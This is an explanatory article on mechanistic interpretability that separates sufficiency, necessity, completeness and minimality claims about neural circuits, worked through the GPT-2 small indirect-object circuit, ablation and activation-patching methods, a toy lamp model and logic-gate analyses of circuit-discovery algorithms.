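# Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and minimality as four different claims about a neural circuit

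## Circuits, knockouts and the four claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small part of a network that researchers hold responsible for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or copying a name from earlier in a sentence. "Responsible" can mean that the part is enough to produce the behaviour by itself (sufficiency), that the behaviour fails without it (necessity), that the part leaves out nothing relevant (completeness), or that it contains nothing superfluous (minimality). Testing each claim takes a different experiment, and a circuit can pass one test and fail another.

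### A language model as a graph

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. The models discussed here are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to.

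Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP, also called a feed-forward layer. Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can read from the vector of an earlier name, or "attend" to the name, and add information about it to the last word's vector. The MLP transforms each token's vector separately. After the final layer, the model turns the last token's vector into logits.

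A model's computational graph, M, has attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, with an edge wherever a later part reads an earlier part's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defined a circuit, C, as a subgraph of M responsible for some behaviour, and set the criteria that most later work uses or adapts. Everything in the model outside the circuit is the complement, M \ C.

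### The indirect-object task

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Their task was indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They generated prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

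Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averages 3.56, which is F(M), the score of the full model. This corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name. The model gives the right name the higher logit on 99.3% of the prompts.

A person could solve the task in three steps: find all the names so far (Mary, John, John), discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this algorithm, and they sort the 26 into seven classes.

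| Class | Heads | Claimed role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal a repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to signal the repetition by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
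| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

The last two classes have no role in the three-step algorithm, but they cause most of the difficulty in testing the circuit. Negative name movers work against the right answer, so removing them improves the score. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. The researchers discovered the backups by accident when they disabled all three name movers at once. They expected the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then looked for the heads that had compensated and kept eight whose effect exceeded 2%. They describe that cut-off as arbitrary,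 so which heads count as part of the circuit is partly a matter of choice.

GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, but as of late 2026 researchers still often test new methods on its IOI circuit. They now also run the same kinds of experiment on models with billions of parameters.

### Knocking components out

The basic experiment is the knockout, or ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with a reference value that lacks the information of interest, run the rest of the model as usual, and measure how the score changes. Three versions are common. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average output over a collection of reference prompts. Swapped-input ablation, which most papers call resample ablation, sets it to the component's output on one other prompt.

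Zero is an arbitrary value for a knocked-out component's output. Later components may depend on an earlier one's average output as a fixed offset, so setting it to zero can break things unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and used mean ablation, which removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and preserves whatever is constant. Ordinary IOI prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would preserve the repetition that the circuit is supposed to detect. The reference prompts therefore use the same templates with three unrelated names, and the researchers averaged within each template so that a given position always has the same grammatical role.

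Replacing a component's output with its average can introduce a value the component never produces. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a circle. If a component's outputs all lie on the circumference, their mean lies at the centre. Using the component's output on a swapped input avoids this problem, because the component does produce that value. Mean ablation is still in use, however. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies three models with three to four billion parameters each, uses "knockout" to refer to mean ablation.

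F(C) is the average task score when everything outside the circuit C is knocked out. The same notation works for any set of components, with the brackets containing the components that are kept. F(M \ C) is therefore the score with the circuit itself knocked out, and F(∅) is the score with every candidate component knocked out.

### Noising and denoising

Swapped-input ablation is one direction of a wider technique, activation patching, which copies components' outputs (their activations) from a run on one prompt into a run on another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) distinguish two directions, noising and denoising. Noising starts from a normal run (say, on the Mary-and-John sentence) and replaces some activations with those from a corrupted run (on a sentence with three different names, for example). If the behaviour breaks, the replaced activations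 were necessary to maintain it. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and puts in activations from the normal one. If the behaviour comes back, those activations were sufficient to restore it.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write both as differences. Let a be the normal prompt and a′ the corrupted one, and let Y(a, K(a′)) be the model's score on a when the components in K take the values they have on a′. Then

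noising effect = Y(a, K(a)) − Y(a, K(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, K(a)) − Y(a′, K(a′))

Noising a component measures how far the score falls, and denoising it measures how far the score recovers. The two results can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one later neuron, which reads the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Noising either one breaks the behaviour. Denoising the neuron alone restores it, because the neuron's normal output already contains the result of the earlier steps. Denoising the head alone does nothing, because the corrupted prompt still lacks the word "Peace". So a single late component can be sufficient to restore a behaviour that it could not produce without the earlier components.

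Many papers say that noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, but this holds only for the components being replaced. Computing F(C) with swapped inputs, for example, noises the circuit's complement and so tests whether the circuit is sufficient. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, set out the four combinations. Noising the circuit should destroy performance, and noising the complement should maintain it; denoising the circuit should restore performance, and denoising the complement should leave the model failing. They also point out that noising the complement is a stricter test of the circuit's sufficiency than denoising the circuit. When an experimenter denoises the circuit, the restored signal can travel onward through components outside it, whereas noising the complement blocks those routes.

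### The claims in words and symbols

The four claims take five lines because necessity is listed twice, once for knocking out a single component and once for knocking out the whole circuit. These are different experiments with different results. Here v is a single component and K is a set of components within C.

| Claim | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour | F(C) ≈ F(M) |
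| Individual necessity | Knocking out one given component of the intact model damages the behaviour | F(M \ {v}) is well below F(M) |
| Joint necessity | Knocking out the whole circuit destroys the behaviour | F(M \ C) ≈ F(∅) |
| Completeness | Nothing relevant is missing, so circuit and model stay alike when both lose the same parts | F(C \ K) ≈ F(M \ K) for every K |
| Node-wise minimality | Every component matters after some set of others has gone | For every v there is a K without v such that F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) is far from F(C \ K) |

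The usual measure of sufficiency is faithfulness, the closeness of F(C) to F(M). Wang and colleagues report the plain gap, |F(M) − F(C)|, which for their circuit is 0.46, or 13% of F(M). Others rescale the score so that total knockout counts as 0 and the full model as 1:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

Replacing C with M \ C in this ratio gives a measure of joint necessity, with an ideal value of 0. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and call it "completeness", though the 2022 criterion of that name is a different claim. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call their version "kill" and reverse the scale, so that 1 means removing the circuit does as much damage as removing every candidate.

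Minimality has more than one meaning too. The 2022 criterion is the node-wise one in the table. (*Interpretability in the Wild* misprints the formula in its main text but gives it correctly in the caption to the plot of minimality scores.) A stricter notion is subset-minimality, which requires that no proper subset of a sufficient circuit is itself sufficient. Many researchers claim neither. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers typically test only whether their collection of components is sufficient, and do not claim to have found the smallest one.

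A lamp with two parallel switches shows how the four claims differ. The lamp lights if either switch is on, and both are currently on. Suppose someone explains the light by pointing to switch A alone. Switch A is sufficient, because the lamp stays lit when B is turned off. It is not necessary, because B keeps the lamp lit when A is turned off. The explanation is incomplete, because removing A from it leaves nothing to light the lamp, while the real lamp stays lit without A. It is still minimal, because it includes nothing superfluous.

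If the claim covers both switches, the pair is sufficient, complete and jointly necessary, although neither switch is individually necessary. The pair passes the node-wise test for minimality because each switch determines whether the lamp is lit when the other is off. It is not subset-minimal, because A alone is sufficient.

Name movers and their backups resemble these switches, except that the backups have most of their effect only after the name movers are switched off. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model with redundant components, that patching in any one of them can be enough to flip a decision even though removing any one of them changes nothing.

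### What every claim is relative to

In full, the 2022 sufficiency claim is roughly that 26 attention heads at specified token positions keep 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on prompts from 15 templates when mean ablation over three-name prompts removes the other heads. The claim specifies a behaviour, a set of prompts, a choice of components and a kind of knockout. Changing any of these produces a different claim, which may be false even if the original is true.

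The behaviour is defined partly by how one scores it. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) define a task as a distribution of prompts, a rule that fixes the right answer and a measure of success. In their retest, the 26 heads are close to sufficient for preferring the right name, with a rescaled faithfulness of 0.956 by average logit difference. But they are far from sufficient for giving the answers GPT-2 gives, since they reproduce only 15.2% of its mistakes.

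The choice of prompts matters because prompts supply both the task inputs and the replacement values. Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the normal and the corrupted prompt. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about which country someone leads will locate the components that deal with the person but miss those that make the answer a country, because both prompts require them equally. For IOI, Sheng and Fu (2026) note in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that exchanging the two names and altering the sentence template can make different heads look necessary.

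The result of a knockout experiment also depends on the components that are never knocked out. Wang and colleagues knocked out only attention heads when they scored their circuit, so "the circuit alone" means 26 heads plus every MLP layer in the model. Those layers affect the result, since knocking out every MLP layer after the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1 and makes the model favour the wrong name. The score also depends on which edges are kept. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits on a copying task in two ways, keeping either all the outgoing connections of each source component or only those their discovery method had selected. Keeping all the connections gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher.

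Miller and colleagues compared kinds of knockout in a case where the right answer is known. They used a tiny transformer that had been built by a compiler, not trained, to compute the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the edge counts as part of the circuit, but under swapped-input ablation it doesn't, because the information is replaced with an identical copy. Both results are correct because the two knockouts define different tasks. For IOI, the same choice determines whether the circuit has to include the components that make the model produce a name at all, or only those that determine which name.

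## How the four claims come apart in small circuits

The lamp with two parallel switches becomes a fuller test case with two additions: a main switch that has to be on for the lamp to light at all, and a spare part that does nothing. Call the main switch A, the parallel switches B1 and B2, and the spare part D. The model M has these four nodes, and its output is

A AND (B1 OR B2)

All four nodes are normally on, and a knockout turns a node off. For a set of nodes S, F(S) is 1 if the lamp lights with only the nodes in S on, and 0 otherwise. So F(M) = 1 and F(∅) = 0. Since every score is 0 or 1, nobody has to decide how close two scores must be to count as the same. Four nodes make 16 possible circuits, few enough to check by hand.

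### Every claim for four circuits

| Claim | {A} | {A, B1} | {A, B1, B2} | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Individual necessity | A | A, not B1 | A, not B1 or B2 | A, not B1, B2 or D |
| Joint necessity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Node-wise minimality | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subset-minimality | No | Yes | No | No |

Knocking out one node at a time identifies only A, because the lamp stays lit when B1, B2 or D is removed alone. The circuit {A} therefore contains every individually necessary node, but it cannot light the lamp. It also fails node-wise minimality, because removing A leaves its score at 0.

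{A, B1} is sufficient. It is also jointly necessary, because knocking it out leaves B2 and D, which cannot light the lamp. To test completeness, we remove each of its four subsets K from both the circuit and the model and compare their scores. Both score 1 when nothing is removed and 0 when A is removed, with or without B1. When only B1 is removed, the circuit has only A left and scores 0, while the model still has A and B2 and scores 1. {A, B1} is therefore incomplete, because completeness requires the scores to match for every K. A researcher who ran only the sufficiency and necessity tests would have no sign that B2 exists.

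Adding B2 makes the circuit complete. {A, B1, B2} differs from the model only by D, which never affects the output, so the two scores agree for all eight choices of K. The circuit is also node-wise minimal, because removing A changes the score immediately, and removing either B node changes it once the other has been removed. However, it is not the smallest sufficient circuit, since {A, B1} is smaller and also sufficient.

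The whole model is complete by definition, because the test compares it with itself, but it contains D, so it is not minimal. Of the 16 circuits, only {A, B1, B2} is both complete and node-wise minimal, and none is both complete and subset-minimal. A complete circuit must include both B nodes, which a subset-minimal circuit cannot do, so anyone describing a model with redundant parts has to choose between completeness and subset-minimality.

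The results also depend on the scoring. In a LessWrong post written for an AI safety training programme in the winter of 2023–24, Niels and Iván analyse nearly the same model, without the idle node, but give partial credit. A does one half of the task and either B node does the other half, so A alone scores 0.5, as does B2 alone. {A, B1} is still sufficient and incomplete, but it is no longer jointly necessary, because knocking it out leaves B2, which scores 0.5, while knocking out everything gives 0. {A} now passes the node-wise test, since removing A lowers its score from 0.5 to 0. Niels and Iván also note that a circuit must include every backup to pass the completeness test, which they call a design decision with arguments on both sides.

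### What follows from what

The 2022 completeness condition contains two of the other claims as special cases. It requires F(C \ K) ≈ F(M \ K) for every K within C. When K is empty, this becomes F(C) ≈ F(M), which is sufficiency, and when K is all of C, it becomes F(∅) ≈ F(M \ C), which is joint necessity. If the two scores differ by at most ε for every K, then the circuit's score is within ε of the full model's, and the score after knocking out the circuit is within ε of the score after knocking out everything.

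These entailments assume that the completeness condition holds for every K, but an experiment tests only some sets. Wang and colleagues included the empty set in their tests of the IOI circuit, but the sampling methods they describe do not specifically select K = C, so their completeness test does not also test joint necessity.

The converse is false, because {A, B1} is sufficient and jointly necessary but not complete. Sufficiency and joint necessity also don't imply each other. {A} is jointly necessary but not sufficient. In the original lamp, which had no main switch, one of the parallel switches was sufficient but not jointly necessary.

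If removing parts never raises the score, as in the lamp, any sufficient circuit must contain every individually necessary component. If it left one out, the lamp would stay lit when that component was removed, so the component would not be individually necessary. Under the same condition, any set that contains an individually necessary component is also jointly necessary. All four circuits in the table contain A, so the joint-necessity row has "Yes" throughout. If a model has one bottleneck, any circuit that includes it will pass the joint-necessity test, even if the circuit is missing many other components. A set can also be jointly necessary without containing an individually necessary component, as {B1, B2} is. In GPT-2 small, a set that contains an individually necessary component might not be jointly necessary, because removing a negative name mover raises the score.

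Subset-minimality implies node-wise minimality. If no proper subset of a sufficient circuit is sufficient, then removing any single node changes the score, so the circuit passes the node-wise test with K empty. The converse is false, because {A, B1, B2} is node-wise minimal but not subset-minimal.

Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, reach the same entailments from a different definition. They call a parameter relevant if changing it affects the behaviour after at least one set of knockouts, and a circuit complete if it includes every relevant parameter. In the lamp, A, B1 and B2 are relevant and D is not, so their definition picks out the same complete circuits as the 2022 one. In general, theirs is stricter. A circuit with every relevant part always meets the 2022 condition, because removing the parts outside it one after another never changes a score. But a circuit can meet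 the 2022 condition while omitting two relevant parts that cancel each other out.

They call a circuit minimal if it contains only relevant parameters, and minimality is independent of both sufficiency and necessity. In the lamp example, M is sufficient and jointly necessary but not minimal, because it includes the irrelevant D. The circuit {B1} is minimal, but it cannot light the lamp, and removing it does not put the lamp out.

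Chang and Bergen searched for small sets of parameters that reproduce a model's bigram predictions, which are predictions of the next token from the current token alone. In Pythia 1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, they found a set with 0.17% of the parameters outside the embeddings. This subnetwork's surprisal for each next token (the negative log of the probability it assigns to that token) correlates at 0.959 with that of a true bigram model. They describe such subnetworks as necessary and sufficient but not necessarily complete, since other parameters might be able to make the same predictions. Sufficiency here refers to bigram predictions, while necessity refers to the model's next-token predictions in general, which get much worse when the subnetwork is removed.

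### The smallest set that works and the smallest set that stops it

The lamp is on when A is on and at least one of B1 and B2 is on. The minimal sufficient sets, which stop being sufficient if they lose any node, are {A, B1} and {A, B2}. The minimal sets whose removal turns the lamp off are {A} and {B1, B2}. Rewriting the condition for the lamp being on as the condition for it being off turns each AND into an OR and each OR into an AND. "The smallest set responsible for the behaviour" could mean either kind of minimal set, and in this model no set is both.

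Either list can still be worked out from the other. A sufficient set must share at least one node with every removal set, since otherwise deleting the removal set would leave the sufficient set intact and the lamp lit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) prove a general version in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, for cases where adding components to a sufficient circuit never makes it insufficient. In those cases, a smallest set that shares a member with every removal set is a smallest sufficient circuit, and a smallest set that shares a member with every sufficient circuit is a smallest removal set. In the lamp, a set that shares a node with both {A} and {B1, B2} needs A and one B node, while A alone is in both {A, B1} and {A, B2}.

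Hadad and colleagues use this to look for the smallest circuits in small image classifiers. They list the removal sets of up to three components and compute the smallest set that contains at least one component from each. No sufficient circuit can be smaller than this set, and in some runs the set was itself a sufficient circuit.

Their assumption does not hold for the IOI circuit, at least when the score is the distance between F(C) and F(M). That distance is 0.1 for a smaller circuit that Wang and colleagues built without the backup and negative heads. It rises to 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, which contains the smaller one, so adding heads made the match worse.

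The lamp also has no single smallest sufficient circuit, since {A, B1} and {A, B2} are equally small. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves a corresponding result for transformers. If two sets of edges overlap little, and their contributions to the logits on a task differ by less than half the margin by which the right answer leads, each set gives a circuit that preserves the model's accuracy. The proof assumes that such a pair exists and treats the network as locally linear, so it shows what redundancy would imply but leaves open how common it is. Some evidence of redundancy in larger models comes from 2024 work, cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, reporting that several parallel circuits in Llama-2 7B write the answer token at the same time.

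In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the term "equivalence class" for a set of explanations that the available experiments cannot distinguish. If the only experiments are knocking out the circuit and knocking out its complement, {A, B1} and {A, B2} are in the same class because both circuits give the same results. Joshi and colleagues therefore hold that a successful ablation shows its effect on the prompts tested, but not that the circuit is the only location of the behaviour.

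### What noising and denoising can find

Researchers usually do not know the circuit in advance, so they patch components one at a time and collect those that affect the output. The components they find depend on the direction of patching. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two imaginary three-node circuits. In each, two inputs feed a third node, and only that node connects to the output.

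In the first circuit, the third node is on only if both inputs are, so noising finds all three nodes and denoising finds only the third, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. In the second circuit, the third node is on if either input is. Now denoising finds all three nodes, and noising finds only the last one, since each input covers for the other. (Their paragraph on this second circuit twice prints "denoising" where the argument needs "noising".)

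They conclude from this that a positive noising result shows that a component is part of the circuit, while a positive denoising result shows that the restored components form a cross-section of it. The "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, for instance, has three connections: from "Nobel" to the attention head, from the head to the neuron, and from "Peace" to the neuron. An experimenter who noises everything else must leave all three intact to preserve the behaviour. Denoising only the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore it, because the head then passes the right signal to the neuron by itself.

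*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), generalizes these examples by describing a circuit as a combination of gates. Each gate consists of a receiver node and the sender nodes that feed it. In an AND gate, the receiver has its effect only if every sender is active. In an OR gate, one active sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, the senders' separate contributions add up.

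Chen and colleagues also built the gates into a one-layer transformer with two attention heads as senders. Each head outputs a constant 1, except that the second outputs 1.5 in the ADDER gate. If x is the sum of the two outputs, the AND gate computes max(0, x − 1), the OR gate 1 − max(0, 1 − x), and the ADDER gate max(0, x). This gives the following outputs:

| Gate | Both senders on | First off | Second off | Both off |
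|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

Noising one sender moves the circuit from the "both on" column to a middle column, which changes the output for AND and ADDER but not for OR. Denoising one sender moves it from "both off" to a middle column, which changes the output for OR and ADDER but not for AND. Their first corollary is therefore that noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates but misses OR gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates but misses AND gates.

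How much of a gate a search misses depends on the method. Chen and colleagues compare three automated methods, each representing a wider family:

- ACDC removes edges one after another and leaves out those that made no difference. When it noises an OR gate, the first edge it tries seems useless and is removed. The second edge then becomes essential and is kept. Which edge survives depends on the order of the search.
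- EdgePruning learns a mask over all the edges at once, with a penalty on the number it keeps. It too keeps one edge of an OR gate, and which one depends on the mask's starting values.
- EAP uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others in place. It finds no edges of an OR gate, since each of them seems to make no difference.

When the methods denoise instead, the same thing happens with AND gates.

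The corollary assumes that the gate's receiver connects directly to the output, as Chen and colleagues say in a footnote. The four-node lamp breaks that assumption because its OR gate feeds an AND gate. Noising one node at a time finds only A, and denoising one node at a time, starting with everything off, finds nothing because no single node can light the lamp. So the two searches together miss B1 and B2.

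An ACDC-style search does better, but its result depends on the order in which it tries the nodes. With noising, it ends with {A, B1} or {A, B2}, each a smallest sufficient set. With denoising, it ends with {B1, B2} if it tries A first and {A} if it tries A last, each a removal set with no unnecessary nodes. Combining the two results gives all three working nodes only when the denoising search starts with A.

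### The smallest edge sets

According to Chen and colleagues' second corollary, a circuit needs every edge of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one edge of each OR gate, to achieve the best faithfulness with the fewest edges. To achieve the best "completeness" with the fewest edges, it needs every edge of each OR and ADDER gate, but only one edge of each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues use "completeness" to mean joint necessity. They cite the 2022 condition but object that testing too few sets K makes it unreliable, so they instead measure how much the model's output changes when the circuit is removed. Under this definition, the corollary restates the contrast between the sets that keep the lamp lit and the sets that put it out. In the conference version of the paper, they use the corollary to explain why most discovery methods rely on noising. They argue that noising finds the edges a small,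 faithful circuit needs, and that the OR edges it misses would not have made the circuit more faithful.

The corollary is exact for separate gates that each feed the output, but it can include too many edges when gates are nested. For the lamp, the "completeness" recipe selects both edges of the OR gate plus one edge of the AND gate, but removing either A's edge alone or the two OR edges alone puts the lamp out. The faithfulness recipe can also select too many edges. If an OR gate combines two AND gates, the recipe keeps every edge of both, although one working AND gate would be enough.

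Replacing the 2022 condition with joint necessity also has a drawback, because the removal test can miss OR gates that a search has only partly recovered. Chen and colleagues identify these as the main source of incompleteness. The circuit {A, B1} omits half of the lamp's OR gate but still passes their removal test, because removing A is enough to stop the behaviour.

### Gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues then looked for the three gates in GPT-2 small. They ran each of the three discovery methods on the IOI task, once with noising and once with denoising. They classified edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

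This sorting works only if the two circuits are about the same size. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include ADDER edges that the smaller denoising circuit left out, and the sorting will mislabel them as AND edges. The researchers chose equal sizes after comparing a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges.

They tested the labels by removing one or two edges leading into the same receiver, with 30 repetitions for each receiver. They measured the damage as the change in KL divergence, which is how far the model's next-token probabilities moved from the original ones. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect.

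The OR result was close to guaranteed, because an edge counts as OR only if the noising search found it unimportant. The AND result is more informative, because the sorting did not ensure that a second removal would add so little. A gate should behave this way if losing one input already disables it.

The gates also fit the roles Wang and colleagues gave the heads. In the circuits found by ACDC, AND gates mostly join heads of different classes. For example, an induction head receives input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. OR gates mostly join heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head, which suggests that those heads are interchangeable. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output, so much of what these circuits do is a matter of degree, and the all-or-nothing logic of the lamp describes only part of it.

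The main experiment tested a method that combines noising and denoising. In the combined version, ACDC adds an edge's two effects before deciding whether to keep the edge, and EAP adds the two gradient estimates. For EdgePruning, the researchers learned one mask for each direction and averaged them, so that the two objectives wouldn't interfere during training. They compared the combined method with noising alone at six circuit sizes, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks: IOI, greater-than (continuing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year) and syntactic agreement (continuing "Many girls insulted" with "themselves").

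Removing the combined circuit did more damage, measured by both KL divergence and accuracy, than removing a circuit with the same number of edges found by noising alone. The gap was widest for EAP, which according to the theory finds no OR edges when it uses only noising. This is good evidence that denoising adds edges that matter for joint necessity, but it does not show that the resulting circuits are complete by the 2022 definition.

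If a noising search keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate, its results should vary from run to run. To check this, Chen and colleagues extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the edges on which each pair of circuits disagreed. They report how much larger the average disagreement is for noising alone than for the combined method. On IOI the excess was:

| Edges in circuit | ACDC | EAP | EdgePruning |
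|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 21.8 | 4.7 | 89.6 |
| 5,000 | 127 | 14.5 | 509.5 |

All the differences are positive, including those on the other two tasks, so the combined method gives more consistent circuits. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise down each column to larger circuits containing more OR gates. But the circuits grow fifty-fold over the same range, and as a share of circuit size, the difference rises only from about 8% to 10% for EdgePruning and falls from 3.4% to 2.5% for ACDC.

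EAP varies least between runs because, according to their theory, it leaves out OR edges every time. A discovery method can thus return the same circuit on every run and still miss the same parts, so agreement between runs is evidence that a result is stable but not that the circuit is complete.

The combined circuits and those found by noising alone were about equally faithful, except with EAP, where the combined method was clearly better. Circuits found by denoising alone were less faithful than either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that their circuits are better without a significant gain in faithfulness, and they describe their contribution as largely theoretical. Their second corollary predicts this lack of gain for ACDC and EdgePruning, which already keep one edge of each OR gate. A second edge adds nothing to what the circuit can do alone, so a team that measures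 only faithfulness cannot tell that it is missing.

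## Working out which claim a written account makes

Researchers usually state their claims about a circuit in words rather than formulas, writing that it "implements" a task or is "responsible for" it. Readers have to decide what these words mean before they can judge whether the experiments support the claim.

### A reading procedure

Five steps turn a sentence about a circuit into a claim that an experiment could contradict:

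1. List the components, the behaviour and the prompts that the writer names, together with the score and the kind of knockout.
2. For each sentence, ask which knockout result would make it false. A sentence about sufficiency is false if the score collapses after a knockout of everything else. A sentence about individual necessity is false if the score survives a knockout of the component in question. If no knockout could make the sentence false, it is about what a component does, or about something other than the model.
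3. Mark the quantifier: does the sentence concern some circuit, the circuit, each part or all the parts?
4. Note what the writer leaves out, such as which parts of the model the experiments never knocked out.
5. Rewrite the sentence as one of the four claims, or as a claim about what a component does. If more than one rewriting fits, keep them all and find the test for each.

The four-node lamp shows how much the quantifier matters. It lights when A and at least one of B1 and B2 are on. The five sentences below are all about the circuit {A, B1}, but only two are true.

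| Sentence | Claim | True? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B1 form a circuit that lights the lamp | Sufficiency | Yes |
| A and B1 are the circuit that lights the lamp | Sufficiency, and no other circuit as small is sufficient | No, {A, B2} also lights it |
| The lamp needs each of A and B1 | Individual necessity of both | No, B2 covers for B1 |
| The lamp needs at least one of A and B1 | Joint necessity | Yes |
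| A and B1 are all the parts involved | Completeness | No, B2 is missing |

Someone who writes "the lamp needs A and B1" could mean either of the two statements about need, one of which is false.

Calling a circuit the only one goes beyond all four claims. Even a complete circuit can contain several smaller sufficient ones, as {A, B1, B2} does. To support uniqueness, a researcher has to search for rival circuits and fail to find any.

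*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists three assumptions that patching studies often leave unstated: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that patching does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and that the score reflects the property of interest. Its example is the IOI study, which it faults for not stating the first assumption. The example fits poorly because Wang and colleagues made completeness a criterion rather than simply assuming it, and they report in their introduction that the circuit fails the most challenging tests. The 2026 paper also gives the number of patched heads as 10, although the circuit has 26. Readers should check the whole of a study before calling an assumption unstated.

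### Five phrases from the 2022 study

The table applies the procedure to five phrases Wang and colleagues use to describe the IOI circuit. The letters match each reading to its test.

| Phrase | Possible readings | Weakest reading | Test each reading needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "completes the bulk of this task" | (a) The circuit alone keeps more than half of the score. (b) The circuit alone nearly matches the model (sufficiency). | (a) | Both: knock out the complement and compare F(C) with F(M). Only the threshold differs. |
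| "responsible for completing the task" | (a) Sufficiency. (b) Joint necessity. (c) Completeness. | The circuit affects the score in at least one knockout experiment | (a) Knock out the complement. (b) Knock out the circuit. (c) Remove the same parts from circuit and model, and compare. |
| "a circuit in GPT-2 small that implements IOI" | (a) The circuit alone performs as the model does (sufficiency). (b) It does so by the three-step algorithm (a claim about roles). | (a) | (a) Knock out the complement. (b) Replace activations with others that the algorithm treats as equivalent, and see whether the answer survives. |
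| "The circuit uses 7 categories of heads" | (a) Each category matters in the intact model. (b) Each category matters after some other knockout. (c) Each category does the job its name describes. | (b) | (a) Knock out each category from the full model. (b) Test node-wise minimality, category by category. (c) Test each role separately. |
| "the most detailed attempt at reverse-engineering an end-to-end behavior" | (a) The researchers tried to explain the behaviour in detail. (b) They explained all of it (completeness, and a known role for every component). | (a) | (a) Compare with earlier studies; no knockout is relevant. (b) Test completeness, then each role. |

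"Responsible for" is the vaguest of these phrases, and it matters because Wang and colleagues use it to define a circuit. Sufficiency and joint necessity do not imply each other, so neither can be the minimum meaning. A writer who uses the phrase claims only that the circuit makes a difference somewhere, and the experiments have to narrow the meaning. Wang and colleagues' main figure is the 87% of the score that the circuit keeps by itself, so in their paper "responsible for" amounts to approximate sufficiency.

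Saying that a circuit "implements" an algorithm can mean that it gives the same answers or that it uses the same method. The three-step algorithm discards repeated names, but a circuit that picked the name occurring least often in the prompt would give the same answers on ordinary IOI prompts. A high F(C) is therefore not enough to establish which of these two methods a circuit uses.

In everyday English, a machine uses a part if the part is at work while the machine runs normally. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) similarly describes mechanistic claims as claims about the computation in the unmodified model, which a successful intervention can bypass. Under that meaning, "uses 7 categories of heads" is too strong, because it counts the backup name movers, which do not normally move the name to the output. The weaker reading, that every category matters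 after some knockout, still includes them.

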